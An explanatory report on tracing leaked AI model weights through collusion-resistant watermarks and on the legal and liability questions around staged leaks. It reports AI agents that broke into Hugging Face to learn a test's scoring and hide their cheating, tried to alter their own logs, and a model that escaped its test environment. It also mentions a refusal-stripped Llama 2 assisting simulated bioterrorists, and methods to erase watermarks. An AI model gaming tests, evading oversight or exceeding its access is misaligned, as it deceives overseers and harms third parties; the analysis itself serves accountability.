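Two or more recipients may merge their copies into a single model. Suppose their codewords are 0011 and 0101. They agree in the first and last positions, so the merged model should still show a 0 and a 1 there. The marks conflict in the middle positions, so the investigator might read 0001 or 0111, either of which could belong to a third person. In *BlackCATT*, Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026) found that with ordinary marks, merging just two copies of an image classifier made the marks largely unreadable while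 the classifier still worked well.

Collusion-secure codes are designed for this problem. The best known are Tardos codes, named after the mathematician Gábor Tardos. The issuer secretly picks a probability for each position in the codeword, then gives each recipient a 1 in that position with that probability and a 0 otherwise. A 1 will be rare in some positions and common in others.

When a leaked copy turns up, the investigator gives every recipient a score. Suppose that at one position the leaked copy has a symbol that a proportion *p* of recipients were expected to receive. A recipient who has the same symbol there gains √((1−*p*)/*p*) points, and a recipient who does not loses √(*p*/(1−*p*)) points. A match therefore adds 3 points if only 10% of recipients were expected to have the symbol, but a third of a point if 90% were.

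These values make an innocent recipient's expected score exactly zero at every position, though chance will still move their total up or down, typically by about √*m* points over *m* positions. Each symbol in the merged copy should have come from at least one colluder, so the colluders' combined score rises roughly in proportion to *m*, and each of the *c* colluders has about 1/*c* of it. For a colluder to stand out from the chance variation in innocent recipients' scores, *m*/*c* must be several times larger than √*m*, so *m* must grow with the square of *c*.

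Karim, Raichur and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-Trace*, give a formula for planning the length of a code:

*m* = (π²/2) × *c*² × ln(*N*/ε) / (1 − 2*q*)²

Here *N* is the number of recipients, ε is the acceptable chance of accusing any innocent one, and *q* is the proportion of bits that the investigator misreads. It is an estimate for large codes and does not guarantee the result. With 1,000 recipients and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false accusation, it gives these lengths:

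| Copies combined | Bits needed with no misreading | Bits needed with 10% misread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 273 | 427 |
| 3 | 614 | 959 |
| 5 | 1,705 | 2,664 |
| 10 | 6,818 | 10,653 |

Guarding against twice as many colluders takes four times as many bits. Other improvements require far fewer extra bits. Reducing the chance of a false accusation from one in a thousand to one in a million adds only 50%, and covering 4,000 recipients, about as many as Meta had for LLaMA, adds 10%. Even 10,653 bits is little more than a kilobyte, in a file that may be hundreds of gigabytes. The difficulty is finding thousands of places for marks that survive alteration, do not interfere with one another and do not make the model worse.

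Fei and colleagues avoid long codes by making merged copies useless. They rearrange part of each copy differently, so that it works normally until it is merged with another. Merging two copies worsened the score on a standard measure of image quality from 23 to 79, where lower is better. This discourages collusion but does not help an investigator identify the people who tried it.

### A watermark for language models with many licensees

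*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) probably reports the most relevant experiment for leaked language models. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. Many of the strongest models now have this design. Liu and colleagues hide the codeword in the router's choices. Each of the codeword's 16 positions has its own secret trigger phrase. When a prompt begins with that phrase, the router picks one of four designated experts, and its choice gives the symbol at that position.

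With four symbols and 16 positions, there are 4<sup>16</sup>, or about 4.3 billion, possible codewords. The developer trains 64 small sets of adjustments to the weights, one for each symbol in each position, and adds 16 of them to the original to make a recipient's copy, so it does not have to train a separate model for each recipient. The training took one to two hours on a single graphics processor for the two models that Liu and colleagues timed, and each new copy then took a few seconds.

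They tested five models with about 7 billion to 30 billion weights: OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Moonlight, Qwen3 and Gemma 4. With access to the weights, they identified the right recipient every time among up to 10,000. They recovered 234 of 240 complete codewords from the models' text alone, and 239 when they could also see word probabilities. The marked copies kept about 97% of the original models' accuracy on four kinds of task, although Moonlight lost nearly 5 percentage points in mathematics.

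Liu and colleagues report no false positives, but they tested for them only on the unmarked originals of the same five models. A test on hundreds of unrelated models would be much more reassuring. Their method does compare each apparent match with the unmarked original before accepting it, and it identifies no one if the evidence is ambiguous.

The marks were hard to damage by accident. After ordinary fine-tuning, at least 98% of the symbols were still readable from the router's choices. Compressing the weights to four bits each also left the marks readable, and the router's choices became unreadable only when compression had made the model useless. Removing a quarter of the experts reduced the share of symbols readable from the router to between 69% and 77%. But the adjustments remained in other parts of the weights, and Liu and colleagues recovered every codeword by comparing those parts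 with the original.

They also report tracing groups of up to 100 colluders, but only with longer codes and 100 recipients. The group of 100 therefore included every recipient, so there was no innocent person to accuse wrongly. With the standard 16-position code, they could reliably name colluders in groups of up to eight among 1,000 recipients, or up to five among 10,000.

Catching eight colluders with a 32-bit code is still surprising, because the planning formula requires hundreds of bits to catch two. The shorter code was enough because Liu and colleagues assumed the colluders would take a plain average of their weights. An investigator who has the original can then work out what fraction of the group had each symbol. With eight colluders and four symbols, a single position can show 165 different mixtures. A Tardos code needs to be longer because it is meant to work however the colluders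 choose among their symbols. The result for eight colluders may not hold if they combine their copies in some other way.

### Stricter tests on smaller models

The two other collusion experiments used much smaller models that sort images or signals into categories, but they tested for false accusations more carefully. Karim and colleagues trained one set of models to recognise interference with satellite navigation and another to recognise objects in small photographs. They gave marked copies to ten simulated recipients and allowed a one-in-a-thousand chance of naming an innocent recipient per investigation. They traced all 160 single copies and 712 of 720 merged pairs, and named no innocent recipient. They also tested an older code, which assumes that the investigator reads every bit correctly, and it led to false accusations in half of the groups.

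The 512-bit mark was designed for two colluders and was less reliable against more. It traced 95% of groups of three in the satellite models and 75% in the photograph models. For groups of eight, it traced 15% in the satellite models and none in the photograph models. A 2,048-bit mark, read from the model's response to secret inputs, traced every tested group of up to five. Both marks made the recipients' copies about 4 to 6 percentage points less accurate. A developer might accept that loss in a detector for jamming signals, but probably not in a leading language model.

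Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues tested a mark that an investigator can read from a classifier's answers alone. They used two common image classifier designs, 20 to 60 recipients and a set of 250 secret test images. Their training method simulates collusion and adjusts the marks so that they remain readable when recipients merge their copies. By the end of training, the researchers could identify at least one colluder in every merged pair. For groups of five, they did so every time with one classifier but missed 54% of the groups with the other. When colluders also pruned and retrained the merged model, detection remained likely for groups of up to three or four.

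Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues saw no false accusations at their normal threshold, but that is not very informative when the intended rate is one in a million. They therefore loosened the threshold to allow a 10% rate of false accusations. After a real leak, they accused the wrong recipient in at most 4.2% of cases. When they tested 250 unrelated models that nobody had stolen, they accused someone 8.4% of the time. Both figures are below 10%, though the second is close to it, and assuming that the one-in-a-million rate would hold equally well is an extrapolation.

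In all these experiments, the researchers who designed a mark also chose the attacks on it. Marks usually survive routine changes such as compression but do less well against someone with the money to train a new model that imitates the leaked one. Karim and colleagues found that such imitation erased every mark they had placed in the weights and some of those in the model's responses. Liu and colleagues assume that the adversary cannot afford to do this on a large scale, which seems fair for a dishonest customer but not for a government or a large AI company.

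### What a successful trace proves

A trace shows that a leaked file came from a copy with a particular recipient's codeword. Like the link in the LLaMA torrent, it does not show who posted the file or whether anyone at the developer wanted it posted. An investigator would need other evidence, such as access logs, to find that out. A very low false-accusation rate doesn't help, because it measures only how often the investigator names the wrong codeword, and the codeword will be right even if a hacker stole the recipient's copy.

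A developer that stages a leak also has an obvious way to mislead the investigation, because it makes the marks. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme cannot distinguish a leak by a recipient from a leak of the same copy by the server that issued it. In the scheme by Liu and colleagues, the developer keeps the original model, the list of codewords and the trigger phrases, and can produce any customer's copy in seconds. If a developer controls all of this, its announcement that a trace leads to a customer is weak evidence that the customer was responsible.

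Some leaked copies may have no recipient mark. A developer can mark copies for recipients only after it finishes training the model, so an unmarked master copy exists, probably along with backups and working copies. If an ownership test is positive but the investigator finds no codeword, the file may have come from inside the company. But an outsider could also have stolen the master copy, or someone could have damaged the mark in a recipient's copy. Marking the internal copies separately would narrow the search to a team or a server, but it would not reveal whether anyone ordered the release.

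### Who should hold the key

An outside enforcer can trust a trace only if someone other than the developer controls the secrets behind it, or at least if the developer cannot rewrite the record of them. In *DAWN* (2019), a scheme that marks the answers a model gives each customer, the developer registers its marks in advance by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the marks. If the developer later changed the marks, they would no longer match the hash. Karim and colleagues use a similar registry so that an independent judge can check which codeword belonged to which recipient and recalculate the scores.

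Registration prevents a developer from reassigning a codeword after a leak, but the developer could still keep a customer's marked copy and leak it. To prevent that, an independent keyholder would have to choose the codewords, add them to the weights and deliver each marked copy to its recipient without letting the developer see it. The keyholder would also have to read the mark from any leaked file, using an original that the developer supplied in confidence. A court-appointed laboratory or a regulator's technical office could do this, as long as it had no stake in the outcome. An office that answers to a government would not be suitable if the enforcer suspects that government of ordering the release.

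This arrangement creates another place from which someone could steal the weights, and developers would have good reason to object. *DAWN* suggests running the judge's checks in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot see. The same hardware could in principle add the marks, so that no employee of the keyholder would handle a readable copy. The keyholder would also need a supply of unused trigger phrases or test images, because presenting any in court could reveal them to other recipients.

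Even a completely trustworthy keyholder could vouch only for the copies it had marked. The developer would still have the unmarked original, which it needs to run the model and train its successors.

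## Telling a staged leak from negligence or theft

An investigator who suspects that a developer staged a leak usually has to rely on circumstantial evidence, such as access logs, ignored warnings and the developer's behaviour afterwards. Most of this evidence also turns up after accidents and thefts, and the developer controls much of it. How much evidence the investigator needs depends on the law, because a ban on deliberate release may require proof of intent, while other rules require only recklessness or negligence.

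### Grades of fault

Suppose an engineer at an AI company uploads its model weights to a public website, and an investigator is examining the chief executive's role. Many American criminal laws follow the Model Penal Code, a template the American Law Institute published in 1962, in grading fault as purpose (intent), knowledge, recklessness or negligence. Courts also treat wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge.

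- Intent: the chief executive wanted the weights public and told the engineer to upload them.
- Knowledge: the chief executive gave the engineer the file for some other reason, practically certain that the engineer would upload it.
- Wilful blindness: the chief executive strongly suspected the engineer's plan and told the security team not to check, so as not to find out. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court required both a belief that the fact was highly probable and deliberate steps to avoid learning it.
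- Recklessness: the chief executive knew of a serious risk that someone would upload the file, had no good reason to take that risk, and took it anyway.
- Negligence: the chief executive never thought about the risk, though a reasonable person running such a company would have.

A ban on deliberate release clearly covers a chief executive who orders one. Legislators could fairly extend it to knowledge and wilful blindness, since someone who is practically certain of an outcome and goes ahead has more or less chosen it. Recklessness is a harder case because a reckless developer may sincerely hope that nothing leaks.

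Legislators would also have to decide whose state of mind counts as the company's. American federal courts can hold a company criminally liable for what an employee does within the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the employee disobeyed instructions. A company might therefore be guilty of an intentional release if an engineer leaked weights to win it more users, even if its chief executive would have forbidden the leak.

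### Sharing weights in the expectation of a leak

Suppose a developer plans to send its weights to 4,000 researchers, and its security staff estimate a 98% chance that at least one of them will leak the file. Managers read the estimate and send the weights anyway, because they want outsiders to study the model. They have not decided to publish the weights, and they may regret a leak. But they knew about the risk, so whether they were reckless depends on whether the research justified taking that risk. That justification is weaker if the researchers could have used the model on the company's own servers. If the estimate had been 99.9%, a prosecutor might argue that the managers were practically certain of a leak and therefore acted with knowledge.

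To prove recklessness, an investigator has to show what the managers believed at the time, not just that an outsider later called the leak predictable. In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a report that a group had gained unauthorised access to its Claude Mythos Preview model through a contractor's systems. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, but thousands of people at those companies probably had access. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, said that this made a leak nearly inevitable, according to Fortune (2026). The report concerned use of the model, not possession of its weights. If a developer shared weights that widely, an opinion like Lindner's would help to show that the developer should have foreseen a leak, which is the test for negligence, but not that anyone at the company did foresee one.

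A developer that expects a leak and shares its weights anyway can therefore escape a ban that requires intent, without staging anything.

### Standards of proof

In a criminal case, prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Courts do not attach a number to this standard, but people often illustrate it with a probability of 95%. In most civil cases, the claimant must show only that its account is more likely than not to be true, a probability above 50%. For some serious civil allegations, such as fraud, American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between the two. Opening an inquiry requires much less, and reasonable grounds for suspicion may be enough.

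An enforcer who cannot prove in criminal court that a release was deliberate may still win a civil negligence case on the same evidence.

### Logs and internal messages

Access logs record which accounts opened or copied the weights, and network logs record how much data left the company and where it went. If an authorised account copied the master file just after someone switched off the alarm for large transfers, an investigator would reasonably suspect an insider. But the logs would not show who had used the account or whether anyone had ordered the release.

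Missing logs are ambiguous too. A company that staged a leak might have destroyed them, but intruders also delete logs, and some companies keep them for only a few months. Slow detection is weak evidence by itself. OpenAI took about a week to learn that its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

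The developer keeps most of these logs and can choose what outsiders see unless the law compels it to hand them over. But cloud companies, internet carriers and the site that hosts the leaked file have their own records, which the developer cannot easily alter. They may delete these records routinely, so an investigator should ask them to preserve the records as soon as a leak appears.

The best proof of intent would be an order to release the weights, which an investigator would look for in the company's internal messages. A press statement describing the theft in detail would also be hard to explain if someone had written it before the weights appeared. But innocent companies prepare general statements for emergencies, and their staff may argue for open weights or joke about leaking them. Finding no order does not clear the company, because the company holds the messages and people planning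 something illegal may avoid writing it down. An employee who received such an order could still testify.

### Security spending and ignored warnings

An investigator can compare a developer's security with the standard it set for itself, since the developer can hardly call that standard unreasonable. Suppose a company has promised that no employee can copy the weights of its strongest models without a second person's approval, and it drops this requirement for one of them a month before that model leaks. The investigator would want to know who approved the change and why. A general shortfall in security would be much less suspicious, because companies often put off planned security work to save money or time.

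Security spending is a crude measure because a company with expensive defences can still make a simple mistake. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms and Major Source Code Leak* (2026) describes how a packaging error at Anthropic exposed 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. A developer could plausibly expose model weights in a similar way. The developer holds the budgets and access rules that an investigator would need, though its insurers and outside auditors may have made their own assessments.

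Ignored warnings are good evidence of carelessness but poor evidence of intent. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the agents' behaviour was. Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) also reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI later had to pause some of its training, and it had no obvious reason to want its agents to attack Hugging Face. The most likely explanation is that the warnings never reached the right people.

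To prove recklessness, an investigator would need to show that a warning reached someone who understood it and could have acted. The developer controls the records of who read the warning, but whoever gave it can often tell the investigator where it went.

### Timing and gain

A leak would look suspicious if it came just after a model failed a required safety test, or a week before a ban on publication took effect. But leaks also tend to happen around launches, when more employees, partners and hosting companies have the files. The first version of the image generator Stable Diffusion reportedly appeared on 4chan shortly before its release in August 2022 (AI Incident Database, *Incident 314*). Although anyone can see when a leak happened, the developer may be the only one who knows about other events that week, such as a failed test.

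Meta and Mistral both gained from leaks they probably did not want, so a gain is weak evidence that the developer staged a leak. Stronger evidence would show that the developer was counting on the gain beforehand, such as a business plan that assumed outsiders would soon have the weights. Investigators would have to get such a plan from the company, whereas download counts and share prices are public. They should also ask who else gained, because theft is more plausible if a rival or a foreign government had more to gain than the developer.

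### Conduct afterwards

Companies that have suffered a break-in often keep quiet, so even an innocent developer may not report a leak at once. Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system* describes a hacker who stole details of OpenAI's designs from a staff discussion forum. OpenAI told its employees and board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no user or partner data.

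Victims may also play down what they lost. Suno, which makes a music generator, confirmed a hack to the news site 404 Media. It said it had discovered a "limited security incident" in November 2025 and that no sensitive personal information had been compromised. But the hacker reportedly obtained email addresses and phone numbers for hundreds of thousands of customers, according to Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code*.

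A company that staged a leak could easily report it promptly and send takedown notices. Suing the suspected leaker or complaining to the police is more informative because it is riskier. The company may have to open its own records, and the accused person can dispute its account. A company that staged the leak would have good reason to avoid this, but some innocent companies avoid it too. Neither Meta nor Mistral is known to have taken anyone to court. Outsiders can usually see whether a company has sued, but they cannot easily judge an internal inquiry, because the company chooses the investigators and decides what evidence they see.

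### When the developer blames the model

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was operating the agent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking abilities with some safeguards switched off, and it said they had attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

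A day before that announcement, OpenAI described a separate incident in which a pre-release model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. The incident makes "the model did it" a more believable explanation for leaked weights.

Neither company appears to have reported that any weights left its systems in the July intrusion. OpenAI's August summary describes agents taking limited private data from Hugging Face and gaining administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems. The company does not mention weights leaving, but does not explicitly rule it out. It quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, but this was a sensible precaution, not a sign that a copy had escaped.

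An investigator checking a claim that a model acted on its own would want records of what it did, including the reasoning it wrote before acting. OpenAI gave about 1,300 such transcripts to outside researchers, who concluded that the agents had already found a way to produce the test answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could hide their cheating. OpenAI's first account of the motive was therefore incomplete, even though the company had no obvious reason to get it wrong.

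The agents had also tried to alter the logs of their own actions, according to Forlini, so an investigator would have to check the transcripts against other records. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own systems, which gave investigators independent evidence. If a model copied its weights from its developer's servers straight to a public website, there might be no second victim with detailed logs.

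OpenAI also kept considerable control over the outside inquiry. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact information. They write that, apart from exceptions they note, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. The period they examined ended on 13 July, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover what its agents had done. They studied the agents' behaviour, but an enforcer would also need to know what the company's managers knew and decided.

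Even if a model copied out its own weights, its developer might still be at fault. Staff might have ignored earlier warnings, or someone might have instructed the model to do it. An investigator would therefore need the model's instructions as well as its transcripts. Forlini points out that OpenAI's August report left out the agents' exact prompt. There is no sign that the prompt told them to attack Hugging Face, and some of the agents reasoned that the attack was probably outside their task.

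### How much the evidence changes the odds

Bayes' rule combines a piece of evidence with the base rate, which here is the share of all leaks that are staged. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 leak in 20 is staged and that some piece of evidence is four times as likely to appear after a staged leak as after any other leak.

If 5 out of 100 leaks are staged, and the evidence appears in 80% of the staged leaks and 20% of the others, it appears in 4 staged leaks and 19 others. The probability that a leak with this evidence was staged is therefore 4/23, or about 17%. An investigator can get the same answer by multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 19 by 4, the ratio of 80% to 20%, which gives odds of 4 to 19.

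The evidence has raised the probability that the leak was staged from 5% to 17%. That may justify an inquiry, especially if the model is dangerous, but not a conviction or even a civil finding that the developer staged the leak, because 19 of the 23 developers did not stage theirs. A prosecutor could truthfully tell a jury that the evidence appears in 80% of staged leaks, and the jury might wrongly conclude that this leak was 80% likely to be staged.

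Changing either invented number makes a large difference:

| Share of leaks that are staged | Evidence 4 times likelier under staging | 16 times likelier | 64 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 14% | 39% |
| 1 in 20 | 17% | 46% | 77% |
| 1 in 5 | 50% | 80% | 94% |

Two independent pieces of evidence that are each four times as likely under staging would together be 16 times as likely, and three would be 64 times as likely. But the evidence in a real case is often connected. One badly run security team could be responsible for missing logs, ignored warnings and a late report, and an investigator who multiplied the ratios for all three as if they were independent would greatly overstate the case against the company.

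If an investigator starts with a 1 in 20 probability that a leak was staged, reaching 95% would take evidence 361 times as likely under staging as under negligence or theft. An authentic written order to release the weights could be that strong, but suspicious timing and an obvious motive almost certainly would not be.

### What past leaks suggest about the base rate

In October 2022 Anlatan, the American company behind the writing and illustration service NovelAI, announced that someone had broken into its code repositories. Files that users identified as the weights of its image generator were soon circulating online. An anonymous post on Hugging Face, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, quotes a copyright complaint from Anlatan to Google, dated 12 November, about the distribution of leaked NovelAI model files. Other users dismissed the post as spam, so it is weak evidence, although the poster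 cited a public archive of such notices.

If Anlatan's account is right, its model weights were stolen, which seems to conflict with the finding by Bengio and colleagues that there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. They may have meant only leading language models, or they may have wanted more confirmation than the victim's own account. It is safer to apply their finding to the most capable models than to all AI models.

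Even a well-documented break-in at an AI company may not involve stolen weights. According to OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), Mistral confirmed a breach in May 2026 after hackers took 450 repositories of source code and training data and threatened to publish them if nobody bought them. Mistral said the hackers had not affected its core systems. Offers to sell stolen material are useful to investigators because the victim does not control them, but they do not prove how the seller got the material.

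In October 2022, Runway and Stability AI disputed who had the right to publish Stable Diffusion 1.5. Runway, which had helped develop the image generator, uploaded it to Hugging Face under its own name. Stability AI, which had paid for much of the computing, called the upload a leak of its intellectual property and asked for its removal. In *🚩 Report : Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face employee, julien-c, announced the request and invited both companies to explain themselves in public.

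Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach and thanked Stability for donating the computing power. Stability then withdrew its takedown request. Runway had openly chosen to publish the model, so this was not a staged leak. But the dispute shows that an enforcer can know who released a model and still have to work out whether that company was entitled to release it. Stability's quick withdrawal is also a reason to be cautious about takedown requests.

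Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest open-weight model, appeared online in July 2024 about a day before its official release, which the licence on the page for Meta's *Llama-3.1-405B* (2024) dates to 23 July. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* reported an alleged leak on Hugging Face, with a download also available through 4chan. The copy was about 764 gigabytes, roughly the right size for 405 billion weights at two bytes each. NewBeeNLP, in *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM*, guessed that the owner of the Hugging Face page had failed to make it private in time. Carelessness is plausible, and Meta had little to gain from disguising a release it was about to announce.

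The NovelAI and Llama 3.1 cases, together with LLaMA, miqu and the first Stable Diffusion, make five reported leaks, and nobody has shown that any of them was staged. If 1 leak in 20 were staged, a random sample of five would have a 77% chance of containing no staged leaks. Even if 45% were staged, that chance would be about 5%. Five cases therefore cannot establish whether staging is rare or fairly common, and a staged leak that fooled everyone would not be counted as staged. The average rate across all leaks would also be the wrong starting point for some developers. A developer whose model had just failed a mandatory test would have a motive for staging a leak, and none of the developers in these five cases had that motive.

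## Whether liability for every leak removes the incentive to stage one

A law could make developers pay whenever their weights leak, whatever the cause. An enforcer would then only have to show that the weights were the developer's and had become public, which is usually much easier than proving that anyone decided to release them. A high enough payment would make staging a leak unprofitable for a developer that can afford to pay it. But honest developers would also have to pay after a theft, and the rule would do little about developers that are bankrupt, anonymous or abroad.

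### What a staged leak costs a developer

Suppose a developer would gain an amount *B* from having its weights public, perhaps through attention or through outsiders' improvements to the model. If it stages a leak, there is a probability *q* that the enforcer proves intent, in which case the developer pays a penalty *F*<sub>d</sub>. Otherwise the enforcer can prove only that a leak occurred, and the developer pays a leak charge, *F*<sub>n</sub>. A developer that cares only about its average outcome has nothing to gain from staging a leak if:

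*q* × *F*<sub>d</sub> + (1 − *q*) × *F*<sub>n</sub> ≥ *B*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer would gain $100 million from staging a leak, the penalty for a proven decision is $500 million, and the enforcer can prove intent in 5% of staged leaks. Without a leak charge, the expected penalty is $25 million, so the developer expects to come out $75 million ahead. The developer would pay the leak charge in the other 95% of cases, so the charge must be at least 75/0.95, or about $79 million, to cancel that gain.

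An honest developer with a 2% chance of theft each year would suffer a leak about once in 50 years, so it would expect to pay 2% of the $79 million charge, or about $1.6 million a year. A developer that stages a leak is certain to owe the full $79 million.

The enforcer could drop the leak charge if it raised the penalty for a proven decision to $2 billion, since a 5% chance of proof would make the expected penalty $100 million. But many developers could not pay $2 billion, and a mistaken finding of intent would ruin an innocent one. Better investigation would also reduce the charge needed. If the enforcer could prove intent in 10% of staged leaks, a charge of $56 million would be enough, and at 20% it would need no leak charge.

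With a $79 million leak charge, a developer that would welcome a leak can still profit if it neglects its security and someone else leaks the weights. Investigators will find no order to release them, so the developer pays $79 million, gains $100 million and ends up $21 million better off. To prevent this, the leak charge has to be at least as large as the whole gain, $100 million here. An honest developer would then expect to pay $2 million a year, and the enforcer could make staging unprofitable without having to prove intent.

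The enforcer has to estimate the developer's gain from a leak, which may be difficult. Even Meta's leaders seem not to have known how much demand there was for LLaMA until it leaked. If the enforcer assumes a gain of $100 million and the developer stands to gain $300 million, the developer will stage the leak and pay the charge.

### Making disguise pointless

Even with a $100 million leak charge, a developer that wants to release its weights has a reason to hide the decision. Announcing the release costs $500 million, while staging a leak costs $120 million on average. A developer with $200 million to gain would therefore stage a leak. If the penalty were $500 million in every case, disguising the release would save nothing, and announcing it could earn the developer credit. But honest developers would then pay an average of $10 million a year.

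A cheaper solution is to lower the penalty for people who report their own violations. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that people can be persuaded to report if the penalty for a reported violation is set at, or slightly below, the average penalty for an unreported one. For example, if officials catch a quarter of violators and fine them $1,000 each, they can fine anyone who comes forward $250. The average penalty stays the same, so people have no more reason to break the rule than before, and officials save the cost of investigating those who confess.

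In the weights example, the penalty for an openly admitted release would fall to $120 million, while a developer that falsely called its release a leak would still risk $500 million.

| Rule | Cost of an admitted release | Average cost of a staged leak | Honest developer's expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500m penalty for a proven decision, no leak charge | $500m | $25m | None |
| The same, with a $79m leak charge | $500m | $100m | $1.6m |
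| The same, with a $100m leak charge | $500m | $120m | $2m |
| $500m for every release or leak | $500m | $500m | $10m |
| $100m leak charge, reduced penalty for admitting a release | $120m | $120m | $2m |

(The last column assumes that the enforcer never wrongly finds that an honest developer staged its leak.)

The $500 million penalty already did little to deter a developer that could stage a leak for $120 million. Legislators may still dislike the last rule because it seems to let developers break a ban cheaply. If the released model is so dangerous that $120 million is plainly too little, the charge for a leak is also too low.

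### Negligence and strict liability

Lawmakers could fine the developer a fixed amount for a leak or make it pay damages to people the leaked model harms. Courts usually award damages under either negligence or strict liability.

Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if the person suing shows that it failed to take reasonable care. According to an essay on Lawfare, courts often treat a breach of a safety law as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, and ignoring industry standards also counts heavily. But a developer with good security can also stage a leak, and it pays nothing for the leak unless the enforcer proves intent.

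Under strict liability, a developer must pay for the harm no matter how careful the developer was. American courts apply it to some abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo doubts that courts would extend it to AI companies under current law, at least if they consider AI socially useful. He expects claimants to have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

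Strict liability for leaks would have a precedent in product liability. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts that American law adopted strict liability for defective products in the mid-twentieth century, partly because injured people had trouble proving that manufacturers had been careless. Courts later drifted back towards negligence in cases about design and warnings, where a claimant must now show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the warning was inadequate. If the same happened with leaks, a developer could defend itself by showing that no reasonable security measure would have stopped the thief. A legislature that wants a strict rule would therefore do better to write it into a statute than to leave it to the courts.

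Strict liability also affects how much risky activity people take on. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) explains that under a negligence rule, a careful driver never pays for an accident and so ignores the danger to pedestrians when deciding whether to make another trip. Under strict liability, the driver expects to pay for some accidents and makes the trip only if it is worth the added risk.

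Each copy of the weights a developer hands out adds to the risk of a leak, just as each trip a driver makes adds to the risk of an accident. If a court decided that vetting each recipient was reasonable care, a developer under a negligence rule could vet 4,000 researchers and ignore that added risk. Under strict liability, it would have to weigh the benefit of each extra copy against the added chance of a leak. Shavell assumes that injurers can pay and that lawsuits cost nothing, and the first assumption in particular may not hold for AI companies.

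A strict rule also has to specify whose actions the developer is liable for. An employer's usual liability for its staff may not cover an engineer who leaks weights out of spite, and it almost certainly would not cover a customer's employee. If the law also made developers liable for recipients' actions, Mistral would have had to pay for the miqu leak, and could have tried to recover the money from its customer under their contract. Such a rule would give developers a reason to choose recipients carefully and stop them from avoiding payment by blaming a recipient.

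### The proposal by Gopal and colleagues

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) contains the most direct proposal for making developers liable for every kind of leak. The paper is about biological weapons, not staged leaks. The researchers organised a hackathon where 17 participants pretended to be terrorists looking for a pandemic virus. They questioned the ordinary version of Meta's Llama 2 and a version retrained not to refuse. The ordinary version refused nearly every openly malicious request, while the retrained one nearly always tried to help.

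No participant found everything a terrorist would need within one to three hours, though one came very close. The experiment had no group using only a search engine, so it is weak evidence of how much the model added.

Gopal and colleagues concluded that developers should pay for catastrophes that result from the spread of their weights, whoever causes them. They noted that under the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, the person who altered and republished a model would probably have been liable instead of its developer. That person may be anonymous and unable to pay for the damage from a pandemic.

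Their plan has four main parts:

- The developer is liable whether it released the weights deliberately, exposed them by accident, or lost them to an insider or an outside attacker.
- Liability applies only to catastrophes above a threshold that lawmakers set in deaths, economic damage or both, such as some fraction of the toll of Covid-19.
- The catastrophe must have been foreseeable, with evidence that the risk was known. The model's contribution to it may be indirect.
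- The developer must carry insurance against such a catastrophe and faces severe criminal penalties if it does not.

The first part would help against staged leaks. A developer could not reduce its liability by blaming an insider or a thief, because it would owe the same amount in every case. An enforcer would still have to show that the risk was known, but that risk concerns what the model could do, which the developer's own safety tests may have recorded. A developer might respond by testing less. Gopal and colleagues expect insurance to discourage this, because insurers would charge more for a model whose dangers were uncertain.

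The catastrophe threshold seriously weakens the deterrent against staged leaks. Suppose one leak in 1,000 leads to a catastrophe that a court can connect to the model, and the developer can pay $20 billion when that happens. Its average cost per leak is then $20 million, well below the $79 million in the earlier example. The developer may also discount a lawsuit that could be years away, while the gain from a leak comes quickly. Damages for catastrophes would therefore need to be combined with a fixed charge due as soon as the weights become public.

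Insurance premiums could supply part of that charge. Gopal and colleagues want the cost of releasing weights to rise with the danger of the model. An insurer would presumably charge much less to cover a model that the developer keeps on its own servers, because a leak is unlikely. A developer could then pay this low premium and stage a leak to avoid the higher premium for an open release. To prevent this, the law could make the developer pay the higher premium after any leak, whatever explanation it gives.

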